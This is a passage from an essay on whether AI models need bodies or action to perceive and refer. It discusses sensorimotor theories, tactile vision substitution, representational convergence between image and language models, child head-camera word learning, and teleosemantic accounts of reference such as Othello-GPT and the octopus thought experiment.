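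Experiments with prisms also bear on premise 3. In 1958, Richard Held and Alan Hein had people wear prisms that shifted their view sideways. Those who moved their own hand learned to correct for the shift, while those whose hand was moved for them did not, although both groups saw the same thing. Held and Hein later drew a similar conclusion from kittens that either walked or rode through the same surroundings. But other researchers found that people could adapt to prisms when their hand was moved for them, and even when it stayed still, particularly if the mismatch between where they saw their hand and where they felt it was made conspicuous. They argued that people need information about the mismatch, and that moving one's own hand is an especially good way to get it.

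### The perceiver who keeps still

Someone who stares at a cup without moving still sees it. In experiments by Mary Potter, viewers could pick out a target picture from a series that changed every 125 milliseconds, which is less time than the eyes need to start a jump (about 150 milliseconds). O'Regan and Noë call seeing without movement an exception and suggest that viewers rely on a few distinctive features of familiar things.

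To support this, they describe an experiment by O'Regan and Tatjana Nazir with three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters. Viewers looked at the middle of a symbol, which disappeared as soon as their eyes moved. They needed hundreds of trials to tell the three apart. Afterwards they often failed to recognise a symbol shown only half a degree (about the apparent width of the Moon) from where they had learned it.

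The viewers did learn, though, so eye movements helped greatly but were not necessary. The procedure also kept each image on one part of the retina, and moving the symbols around the screen might have provided the missing variety. Engineers do something like this when they train image networks on randomly shifted and cropped copies of each picture.

In *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006), Noë writes that what people perceive depends on what they do, what they know how to do, or what they are ready to do. This wording allows for perception in someone who is keeping still, since that person may still have the know-how or the readiness. Which perceivers qualify depends on which of the three requirements is applied.

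| Requirement | Person staring at a cup | Person who has lost all movement | Model trained only on recordings | Model trained on robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting now | No | No | No | Only while it controls a robot |
| Having acted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the recorded actions count as its own |
| Being able to act | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it has a robot to control |

If perceiving required acting at that moment, someone who kept still would see nothing, so few would defend that version of the view. If it required only the ability to act, the view would have trouble explaining how totally paralysed people perceive, unless being ready to issue a command to move is enough. There is some evidence that it is. When people try to move an eye that they cannot move, the whole scene seems to jump although neither the eye nor the scene has moved, so the command alone changes what they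 see.

Requiring that a perceiver has acted in the past best fits the case of a person who becomes paralysed late in life, but it is hard to reconcile with premise 2. If perceivers interpret what they sense by using knowledge, it should not matter how they got that knowledge. A network copied from a robot with years of practice would have the same knowledge as the robot without ever having acted. A defender can still require past action, but then needs a reason other than the skill that action produces.

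### Seeing through the skin

The best-known evidence for the action view comes from devices that deliver a camera's picture through the skin. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) described one with a 20-by-20 grid of vibrators, 12 millimetres apart, in the back of a dental chair. Each vibrated when its part of the picture was bright. The camera stood on a tripod, and the person in the chair aimed it by turning two wheels. The researchers tested 25 people blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood, and more than 50 sighted people.

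People learned to tell shapes apart faster and more accurately when they could move the camera. With the camera fixed and nobody correcting their mistakes, they were still near chance at telling a circle, a square and a triangle apart after 60 trials. With correction, they reached 60 per cent correct after 54 trials, taking about 6 seconds per answer. When they could also move the camera, they were always right by the third block of 18 trials and answered within a second. People reported feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it.

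Some blind users went on to recognise about 25 objects, including a coffee cup and a telephone. Recognising a new object could take 15 minutes at first, but by its fifth appearance they could often name it within 10 seconds. They could also describe how objects were arranged on a table when some partly hid others. One user, a psychologist blind from birth, had taught students for years that things look larger as they come closer. He first perceived this himself in the chair, when an object came towards the camera and its pattern spread across his back.

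O'Regan and Noë treat these results as support for their central claim. Mandik (2005) draws the same conclusion in terms of premise 1, arguing that the pattern on the skin cannot by itself determine what the user perceives at a distance and that action contributes the rest.

O'Regan and Noë describe an even simpler device, from work by Charles Lenay, in which a single light sensor on the arm sets off a vibration or a beep. The signal contains no picture, so it has no shape, size or depth. The user can still locate a lamp by aiming the sensor at it from several arm positions, judging distance entirely from how the signal changes with movement. Moving the sensor 30 centimetres sideways means turning it by about 27 degrees to keep it on a lamp 60 centimetres away, but by only about 6 degrees if the lamp is 3 metres away.

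But the calculation needs only the sensor's position and angle, and would give the same answer if someone else moved the arm. Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, develops this objection to premise 2. Skin signals normally come from something touching the body, so the brain starts from that explanation. If the signals change whenever the user turns a camera, touch becomes an unlikely cause. By controlling the camera, the user also knows where it is pointing, and needs to know this to turn clues about the space in front of the camera into locations relative to their own body. On this account, the user needs the information, but could in principle get it without controlling the camera.

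White and colleagues' results fit both explanations, because moving the camera gave people a changing pattern, knowledge of where the camera pointed, and control over it. Their fixed camera took away at least the changing pattern and the control. An experiment could remove only the control by having a motor turn the camera while the user kept a hand on it and felt where it pointed. The action view predicts that such users would struggle to perceive objects in front of them, while Briscoe's account predicts that they would learn to do so.

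Some results from the 1970 work are evidence against the need to control the camera. White and colleagues first thought that people could recognise almost no patterns with a fixed camera, but later corrected this. Six experienced blind users judged whether stripes were vertical or horizontal, and six sighted people did the same from a screen showing which vibrators were on. The two groups made one error in 480 judgements and hardly moved the camera, although the researchers encouraged them to. It was harder to tell which edge of a tilted checkerboard was nearer. All the blind users scanned the board with the camera and were right 83 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for sighted people. Movement seems to have mattered more for depth than for flat patterns.

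Changes that the user did not cause could also convey depth. When two rods turned on a turntable in front of the camera, some sighted people described them as moving in depth the first time they felt the display. Users ducked when someone suddenly zoomed the lens, and one trained user threw up his arms to ward off an object in front of him, although the vibrators were on his back. He had plenty of practice at controlling the camera, which fits the reading that a perceiver must have acted at some time. The newcomers at the turntable are harder to explain on that reading, though they had a lifetime of ordinary seeing and moving.

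Loomis, Klatzky and Giudice (2016) report that no general-purpose system for turning sight into touch or sound had become reliable enough for everyday life. White and colleagues thought the coarse display limited people more than the skin did.

### Needs as well as movement

Users of these devices who had learned to recognise objects also reported being disappointed that they felt nothing when they looked at pictures of people they loved. Paul Bach-y-Rita, who led much of this work, concluded that the devices did not provide real visual experience. O'Regan and Noë think they did, and that feelings are tied to the kinds of sensation a person had when those feelings formed.

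Kadambi and colleagues make such feelings central to their 2025 proposal about multimodal models. They say that these models lack external embodiment, because they don't interact physically with the world, and internal embodiment, because they have no bodily state to regulate. When someone at dinner is asked "Where is the salt?", they understand it as a request, sense where the salt is relative to their own hand, and prepare to pass it. Kadambi and colleagues argue that a multimodal model links the words and the picture to other words and pictures, and can describe hunger without needing food.

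They would supply the missing half by giving models internal variables, such as energy, heat stress and arousal, that change over time and alter what the system finds rewarding. One proposed test has an agent keep these variables stable by resting or looking for food, even when this conflicts with its assigned task. They also cite simulated agents that helped each other only when the internal state of one affected the other, and hope that a similar link would make AI systems more considerate of people.

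Kadambi and colleagues also point to failures of perception. Almost anyone sees a person in a dozen dots placed at the joints of a human figure, but the three models they tested in October 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to recognise the figure when the image was rotated by 20 degrees. This is weak evidence that a body is necessary, because Gemini 2.0 had mistaken even the upright figure for a constellation, and its successors recognised it without a body. Kadambi and colleagues expect better training to remove many such errors, so their case rests mainly on the models' lack of bodily experience.

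One reply is that needs explain why a cup matters to someone, not how they recognise it. Someone who is thirsty and someone who has just had a drink both see a cup. If that is right, a model without needs could know what is in a picture even though nothing in it matters to the model. Defenders of the view can answer that needs also shape which distinctions a creature learns to make, as when hunger leads it to learn what is edible. But this is a claim about learning, and a model can learn many of the same distinctions from people who already make them.

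Another reply is that the proposed energy level, which would fall with effort and rise with rest, is itself a number in a program. Anyone who thinks it would supply internal embodiment has therefore accepted that a simulated need can count. But an organism that runs out of energy dies, whereas a program that runs out of simulated energy can restart from a saved copy, so designers would have to decide whether anything was really at stake for it.

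*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from child development. Children create their own sequence of lessons by acting and seeing what happens, while engineers choose a model's data in advance, however carefully they order it. Models trained to control robots are a partial exception because they can act, but they usually don't develop gradually from simple to complex. This version of the objection depends less on having a biological body than on choosing one's own experiences, which a program exploring a simulated world can also do.

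## The view that enough observation is sufficient

People who think observation is enough accept that one photograph could show scenes of many different sizes, but reply that no model learns from one photograph. A training set contains millions of pictures, films and sentences from the same world, and an explanation that fits one of them often conflicts with others. A cup photographed on a bare table could be 80 centimetres wide, but that size is implausible given thousands of other pictures of people holding a cup in one hand.

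On this view, a network gains knowledge of regularities in the world by learning to predict what it observes. For example, it might be trained repeatedly to fill in the hidden second half of films in which things slide off tables. Memorising every film would not help it with new ones, but some internal stand-in for edges, support and falling would help it do better on all of them. Training therefore favours such a stand-in, although the network never pushes a cup off a table itself.

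How much a network can learn about the world from observation is an empirical question. Video generators have trained on footage of many falling objects, yet most of the generators that Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested still got gravity wrong.

### Do separately trained models converge?

If recordings contain the world's structure, networks that learn from different recordings should end up organised alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks grow and train on more data and more tasks, their embeddings converge on "a shared statistical model of reality", whether they learn from pictures, text or something else. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things.

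Two networks' embeddings can't be compared number by number, because the lists differ in length and the same position stands for different things in each. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture i, they found the ten pictures with the most similar embeddings in an image network, and for its caption, the ten captions with the most similar embeddings in a language model. The score is the share of neighbours in common,

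score(i) = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / 10

averaged over all the pictures. If a picture of a cup and its caption have two of their ten neighbours in common, that pair scores 0.2. Identical organisation would give 1, and unrelated embeddings about 0.01.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues found that the language models that were best at predicting text also agreed most with image networks. But the highest agreement score was only about 0.16, meaning that the models shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. The researchers left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. They also found that, among 78 image networks, those that handled more visual tasks resembled each other more.

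They expect convergence partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each added task rules some out. Their more exact argument is that pictures and text have a common cause. Imagine that the world is a sequence of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and one caption. A contrastive learner that trains to tell events close together in time from randomly chosen ones ends up with embeddings whose similarity is

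similarity(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ) + constant

where P(a) is how often event a happens and P(a, b) is how often a and b happen close together. Say that pouring coffee and lifting a cup each have a probability of 0.01, and the two together 0.005. The ratio is 0.005 / 0.0001 = 50, and its logarithm is about 3.9. A learner that sees only pictures meets the same frequencies as one that reads only captions, so both arrive at 3.9.

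The argument holds only if each picture identifies its event, and real pictures often don't. A photograph of a cup doesn't show how big the cup is, and a caption leaves out far more. Huh and colleagues accept this, noting that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that agreement can rise only as far as the information shared by the two kinds of input allows.

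Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, went further and proved a version of the hypothesis. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, trains on pairs of inputs. The network learns to give both members of a pair nearly the same embedding, and a second term in the loss keeps the embeddings spread out, because otherwise the network could give everything the same one. Suppose that the pairs of pictures link the same states of the world as the pairs of captions. Then two networks that train separately will satisfy

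f_image(picture of z) = Q₁ h(z) and f_text(caption of z) = Q₂ h(z)

for every state z, where h is a single embedding of the world and Q₁ and Q₂ are rotations. Rotating a set of points changes none of the distances between them, so the neighbours would match exactly. The proof is short. If every state has its own picture, the picture is just another name for the state, and learning from pictures is the same problem as learning from captions with different labels. The theorem also assumes a finite world, unlimited data and a best solution that is unique except for rotation.

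Real training differs from this. Two captions of one scene share only the scene, while two halves of one caption also share the writer's choice of words, which no picture contains. Balestriero and LeCun show that predicting the next word resembles learning from two halves of one caption. When they trained on pairs of texts about the same web image, a small text network needed 21.6 million samples to agree with an image network as well as next-word prediction did after 900 million. A larger version scored 0.184 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, against 0.154 for a language model about 660 times its size.

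That text network received no pictures, but its input depended on them indirectly. For each image, it received the text from the web page and two descriptions that another model had written after processing the image, so the pairing of texts came from a system with access to the scene.

The theorem also treats viewpoint as a nuisance, because captions don't specify exactly where the camera stood. Balestriero and LeCun note that a model acting through a camera would have to keep track of viewpoint, and their proof doesn't cover models that predict the result of a given action. This matters for the dispute with the action view because many of O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor contingencies concern changes of viewpoint.

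### What later tests found

The way researchers measure agreement can inflate it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two causes. With a small sample, long embeddings look somewhat alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score. Networks of 24 and 32 layers, for example, allow 768 comparisons. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, recalculating the scores, and counting only agreement beyond what the shuffled data gave. Measures of the overall layout then lost most of their convergence. The overlap in neighbours survived, which suggests that the networks place the same things near each other, but at different distances.

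Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that image and language models agree only roughly even on which items are nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. Among millions, an image network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. For one such pair, the agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still far above chance but amounts to one shared neighbour for every dozen or so pictures. The larger set alone does not explain the drop, since two image networks, or two language models, kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 as candidates were added. Agreement between pictures and text held steady only when the number of neighbours compared also grew, to 1 per cent of the candidates.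 Sound and video showed the same pattern.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend of 2024 had not continued. Agreement with image networks levelled off among newer language models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing description doesn't fully explain the gap.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by changing the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general-knowledge exam and agreement with an image network was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a program cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so how clean a caption is seems to matter more than how long it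 is. Agreement rose above 0.3, higher than in some models trained on pictures and captions together, but two networks with the same kind of input reached about 0.5. These tests used 1,024 pairs, so they don't refute Koepke and colleagues' finding about fine detail.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a rival explanation for even the coarse agreement, attributing it to shared pressures. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. Light-sensing cells evolved several times because different animals faced similar problems, but the animals still differed in other ways. Networks also face overlapping demands, because they train on photographs and captions made by people, who tend to photograph and describe the same things for the same reasons.

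*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) reports substantial similarity between language models, models trained on pictures and text, and a model that learned by acting, though it leaves more complex tasks and environments for later work. This suggests that acting doesn't reorganise broad categories very much, but it may still add something. If pictures and captions both leave out how heavy a cup is, for example, an image network and a language model can represent the cup in perfectly matching ways and both lack its weight.

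### Knowledge that other people gathered

A model's training data does contain information about weight, though, because people write about it. The model receives text passively, but the people who wrote it learned by acting. Someone who writes that a handle was too hot to hold has touched it, and a recipe reflects what happened when people tried other quantities. A network can better predict the last word of "She picked up the hot pan without a glove and burned her" if its embeddings link heat, pans, gloves and hands.

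*Beyond Individuals* (Taniguchi, 2025) suggests that language is a representation formed by a group rather than inside any one person's head, and that predicting the next word can recover some of the group's model of the world. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) develops the idea mathematically. In its account, many agents with bodies each learn from their own sensations and movements, then settle on shared signs to communicate about them. The signs come to combine what all the agents have learned, and a language model trains on those signs.

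This also weakens one objection to learning from observation. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, points out that two worlds can look the same to an observer and still respond differently to an intervention. But a report that a car started after a mechanic changed the battery describes an intervention and its result, so a reader can use it without touching the car if the report is accurate.

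Text also carries sensory knowledge. Huh and colleagues computed how similar colours are from the contexts in which their names appear in text and, separately, from which colours occur together in photographs. Both methods roughly reproduced the arrangement of colours that people perceive. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes work in which embeddings of written descriptions predicted how similar people found various images, sounds and videos, about as well as many networks that processed the images and sounds directly. People who can see and hear wrote the descriptions, so their perception shaped the data.

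Inherited knowledge has gaps where people have no reason to write something down or can't put it into words. People rarely write about how hard to grip a paper cup, and nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a description. Film fills some of these gaps by showing hands at work, and engineers have adapted video-prediction models to control robots. But film doesn't record the force of a grip.

Defenders of the action view can fairly say that all this knowledge originally came from beings with bodies. That does little to weaken the claim that a particular learner need not act, but it would rule out the stronger claim that nobody ever had to act.

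### One child's head camera

Results from web-scale training leave doubt about whether the observation view applies to people, who learn their first words from much less data. Vong, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), using recordings from *SAYCam*, a project in which three children wore head cameras for about two hours a week. They used 61 hours from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, roughly 1 per cent of his waking time, which gave 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. They trained a contrastive network to give similar embeddings to a frame and the words spoken at the same moment.

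The test resembled one that psychologists use with infants. The network received a word and four pictures, and its choice was the picture whose embedding was closest to the word's. For 22 things that were common in the recordings, such as a ball, a crib and stairs, it chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched their frames, the score fell to 26.7 per cent, so the network had learned from words and sights occurring together. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web, scored 66.7 per cent.

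The network did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. On 64 kinds of object photographed against a white background, it scored 34.7 per cent, while CLIP scored 99.4 per cent. It had also linked the word "hand" to sand, because adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing in sand. A child can also learn about hands by feeling and moving his own. But CLIP did poorly on "hand" too, so part of the problem may have come from the test pictures.

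Vong and Lake (2026) repeated the work in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, using about 500 hours of video from all three children and automatic transcripts. On 41 categories, the best networks for each child scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest score belonged to a child whose parents often talked to each other about things the camera didn't show. When tested on pictures with white backgrounds, the networks for two of the children scored only 30 and 28 per cent. The result holds for more than one child, but what a network learns depends heavily on whether adults talk about what is in view.

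The child helped to determine what the camera recorded. It sat on his head, so it pointed wherever he turned, and he brought things into view by crawling towards them and picking them up. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* notes that an infant's view differs from a parent's view of the same surroundings because active infants keep moving in pursuit of their own goals. Adults in turn respond to what a child is doing. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions, attention and social engagement supported their network's success. Although the network received the recordings passively, a learner with a body had already selected what they showed.

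The study therefore shows that a learner can pick up many first nouns without moving or choosing anything itself, but not that the child's choices were unnecessary. Training a network on film from a fixed camera in the same rooms for the same hours would help test this. If that network did about as well, the child's choices would matter little, whereas a large drop would suggest that good data for word learning depends on someone acting. The study also used single still frames, which probably made verbs harder to learn, and the transcripts supplied the boundaries between words, which infants have to find for themselves.

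### Likeness and reference

Even if the patterns in an image network and a language model matched perfectly, a critic could still say that the match doesn't make either pattern about cups. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) describes this worry, a version of Harnad's problem, for models trained on text alone.

*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) uses the similarity between vision and language models to address whether a model can learn what words refer to from text. If word and picture embeddings have similar geometry, a simple linear map can link the word "cup" to pictures of cups. The language model would then have learned most of what reference requires from text alone.

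Eichholtz, in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, rejects this view for several reasons. One is that the methods for finding the map between words and images bring in meaning from outside. If a researcher supplies matched pairs of words and pictures, it is the researcher who has linked the words to what they refer to. Balestriero and LeCun have since partly answered this objection by aligning a text network with an image network without any matched pairs, using only the shape of the two sets of embeddings. On a test with 100 kinds of object, the right label was among the first five guesses 64 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent by chance. This can work when the shape is irregular, just as an unlabelled street plan of Paris fits the city in only one position, while a plan of a perfect grid would fit in many. However, their text network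 had help from picture descriptions, so some meaning still came from outside.

Eichholtz's deeper objection is that structural likeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made a related argument that anyone can find any structure in a large enough collection by choosing suitable relations between its members. Saying that the world has the same structure as a model would then mean little more than that the world contains enough things. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) replies that this argument works only if any relation is allowed. Embeddings reflect a particular relation, such as which things tend to occur together, and the claim that the world has that relation could be false.

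The reply answers Newman's objection but not Eichholtz's. A photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, but it is a photograph of the first because light from the first twin produced it. The word "cup" refers to cups even though it looks nothing like one. So likeness can't be what makes an embedding about something.

The observation view is stronger if it treats similarity between embeddings as evidence of a shared cause. If embeddings of pictures and embeddings of words fall into similar patterns, a plausible reason is that cups, dogs and tables influenced both, through light in one case and through people's sentences in the other. Gröger and colleagues' test with shuffled captions rules out pure chance as the explanation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) asks for a further criterion that fixes what a representation is about, which the test doesn't provide.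 Eichholtz also asks for one, arguing that reference commonly requires the right history, including a standard by which a use can be correct or mistaken, and that a linear map between embeddings can't supply that history.

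## The view that reference comes from training history and not from a body

Eichholtz's requirement of the right kind of history leads to the third view, which Coelho Mollo and Millière have worked out in most detail. Their vector grounding problem (a vector is a list of numbers, such as an embedding) applies Harnad's question to networks. They ask whether a model's internal states are themselves about things such as cups, or whether only the people who read its output connect it to those things. They first circulated the paper in April 2023, and the final version appeared in February 2026.

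Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand language, have minds or are conscious. Some nerve cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and most researchers would say that these cells represent edges, though no cell understands what an edge is. A state inside a model could be about cups in the same way.

### Why a link to sensations is not enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that sensorimotor grounding only links one representation to another. For example, a network's embedding for the word "cup" might lie close to its embeddings for pictures of cups. Something still has to make the picture embeddings about cups and not merely about patches of brightness. If they are about cups because they resemble cups, then the resemblance, not the link to the word, explains the reference.

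They find the same gap in three other things that researchers call grounding: a word's relations to other words, the agreement two speakers reach about what they mean, and a link from words to a database. Each connects representations to other representations.

According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the final version also considers a second sense of sensorimotor grounding, which is direct contact between the world and a sensor such as a retina or a camera. But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a state needs such contact to be about something. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because what they have heard and read goes back to people who worked with it.

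### Information and selection

For the positive part of the theory, Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by what the state is for.

- **Information.** The state carries information about the thing because the two are causally connected, perhaps by a long chain. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke.
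- **Selection.** Evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information.

Carrying information about something is not enough to refer to it, since every effect carries information about its cause. An account based on information alone also leaves no room for mistakes. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the standard example of a frog whose nerve cells fire when a fly passes and occasionally when a bee does. If the cells were about whatever sets them off, they would be about "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Selection makes firing at a bee an error, since frogs have these cells because catching flies fed their ancestors. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the general rule that an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped, in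 the past, to create or reinforce the behaviour.

Language models meet the information condition fairly easily, because people who had handled cups wrote the text they train on. The chain from the cup to the model is shorter with photographs and film. Selection is harder to establish, because the first and longest stage of training rewards a language model only for predicting the next word, and that seems to be a task about words.

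### A board position and a true answer

The clearest case is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. A legal move in Othello traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own.

To test whether a network contains some piece of information, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read it from the network's internal numbers. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that probes could read the state of each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. To test whether the network uses this information, they changed it. Suppose three squares in a row are empty, "yours" and "mine". Playing on the empty square is legal because it traps the opponent's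 disc. If the researchers change the internal state of the middle square from "yours" to "mine", the move no longer traps anything in that row, and it should become less likely in the network's predictions unless another line still allows it. The predictions did shift to match the altered boards.

The network meets the selection condition because training strengthened states that track the board, which help it predict moves in positions that were not in its training data. These states can also be wrong. If the network marks a square as "mine" when it is "yours" and then predicts an illegal move, we can trace the error to that state, and correcting the state should correct the move.

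Othello is a favourable example, however. A complete list of moves fixes the position exactly, whereas a caption or a photograph leaves out a cup's size and weight. Later work also suggests that the network relies on many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent model of the game. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that prediction alone probably gives internal states this kind of content only in limited areas. They expect it to happen at all because there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that keeps track of the situation needs fewer parameters than one that memorises sentences.

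For ordinary conversation they rely on a later stage of training, in which people compare a model's answers. One method, direct preference optimisation, takes a better and a worse answer to the same question. Let r be the factor by which training has raised the probability of the better answer, divided by the same factor for the worse one. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss is

loss = −log( r / (r + 1) )

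Suppose the question is whether a full cup falls much faster than an empty one, and the judges, who rank answers only by accuracy, prefer "no". Before this training, r is 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training triples the probability of "no" and halves that of "yes", r is 3 / 0.5 = 6 and the loss falls to 0.15. The model could memorise the answer to one question, but across thousands of them it does better if it has internal states that track how things fall, and training strengthens those states. Success in training now depends on how cups fall as well as on words. A state that sometimes leads to false answers can still be about falling cups, because it can now misrepresent how they fall.

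Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should determine whether a model's output means anything, when models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaningful states are separate. Simple animals have states that are about things, and a complicated system might produce impressive output without having any such states.

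On this view, two models can behave identically even though only one has states that refer to anything. If an untrained model's random starting numbers happened to match those of a fully trained one, it would give the same answers to every question. Its states still would not be about anything, because no process put them there for a reason, although even a little further training would begin to change that. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, since its numbers are what they are because training set them in the original. The theory therefore cannot be used to predict behaviour from reference. Knowing that a model's states refer to cups, for example, does not help predict whether it will misjudge a cup's size.

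### Pixels and robot arms

If reference depends on training history, then neither multimodality nor embodiment is necessary for it, since a model trained only on text can have the right history. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that neither is sufficient.

Their example of pixels without reference is CLIP, the OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. Its training data came from people photographing and describing real things, but training rewarded it only for finding the right pairs, and they see no obvious pressure on it to track anything beyond what the matching requires. This seems harsh compared with their treatment of Othello-GPT, which training rewarded only for predicting moves. Tracking cups helps a model match pictures of cups with captions about cups, much as tracking the board helps a model predict moves. They call reference in CLIP doubtful, not impossible, and given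 this comparison the doubt should probably be mild.

Other multimodal models attach a picture encoder to a language model whose weights stay fixed. On this account, such a model keeps whatever reference the language model already had, and the encoder adds none. Many recent models, including NVIDIA's, are different because their language models were also trained on pictures.

On this view, connecting a model to a robot does not by itself change what the model's states refer to. In SayCan, a Google system from 2022, a language model broke a spoken request into small steps and a separate controller moved the robot. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded. If the robot dropped a cup, the model's weights stayed the same, and its states still referred to the same things.

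Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into movements. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call models of this kind the most interesting recent cases, naming Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. At least some internal states survive the training of such models because they help the system choose actions that bring about a particular result. So a body can add to reference, provided that training connects the model's states to what the body does. How far this holds depends on the training signal. If a model only copies recorded demonstrations, training rewards agreement with the person who steered the robot, whereas a reward for getting the cup upright on the shelf depends on the physical result.

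Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents unlike any human concept. Models learn under pressures that no animal has faced, so their states may divide up the world in unfamiliar ways even though people produced the data. A state that people label "cup" because it usually responds to cups might track a mixture of shape, typical background and words common in captions. In a system that combines a language model with memory, tools and a robot, the content might belong to the language model, to one module or to the whole system. They leave both questions open, and allow that theories made for animals may be the wrong ones for networks.

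### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument against meaning in language models comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller. They imagine two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well, and when the islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it gets by with vague praise. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller conclude that a learner exposed only to the form of language cannot learn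 meaning, which they define as a relation between words and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate.

The bear example is the weaker part of the argument. The octopus fails partly because it has overheard only two people, neither of whom had mentioned fighting bears. A model trained on a large share of the web has processed plenty of advice about bears and sticks and can pass some of it on. This doesn't refute the claim about meaning, since a model could still produce useful advice by recombining words that mean nothing to it.

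The octopus fails only one of the two conditions. The messages carry information about the islands, because the islanders write about what they see and do. But only the messages have selected its habits, and none of those habits survived because a catapult worked. If the octopus spent months giving advice and changed that advice whenever the islander reported a failure, it would begin to meet the selection condition without leaving the water.

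Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the right kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. Millière and Buckner survey several replies. Koch (2025) proposes that a model's design, which makes it continue the patterns of past use, can take the place of a speaker's intention to use a name as others do. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement for intentions, partly because children pass names on without any elaborate intention. The dispute affects Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument less than most, because they start from a model's internal states, and internal states such as the edge detectors in a person's visual cortex can represent things without anyone intending them to.

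### Thermometers

In a comment below the 2026 post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer's reading also correlates with temperature, yet no one thinks a thermometer understands temperature. Stegemann thinks more complicated causes change nothing in principle. This may be a sound objection to the claim that machines understand, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue only that machines can refer to things.

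A second commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, makes the point harder to dismiss by asking how a chatbot differs from an oven's temperature controller, which also has internal states that engineers tuned because they guide successful behaviour. There may be no difference that matters for reference. Millière and Buckner allow that an artificial system's functions can come from its designers' intentions, so a controller could represent temperature, and misrepresent it when a sensor fails. Accepting this keeps the theory consistent but makes its conclusion less exciting. A chatbot's states track many more things than the controller's, and the chatbot combines them much more flexibly, but neither condition measures that.

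Stegemann also holds that no causal account could explain meaning. If that is right, the theory fails, but so does any causal account of how brain cells come to be about things, a question Kryszak puts to both sides.

### Does somebody have to touch the cup?

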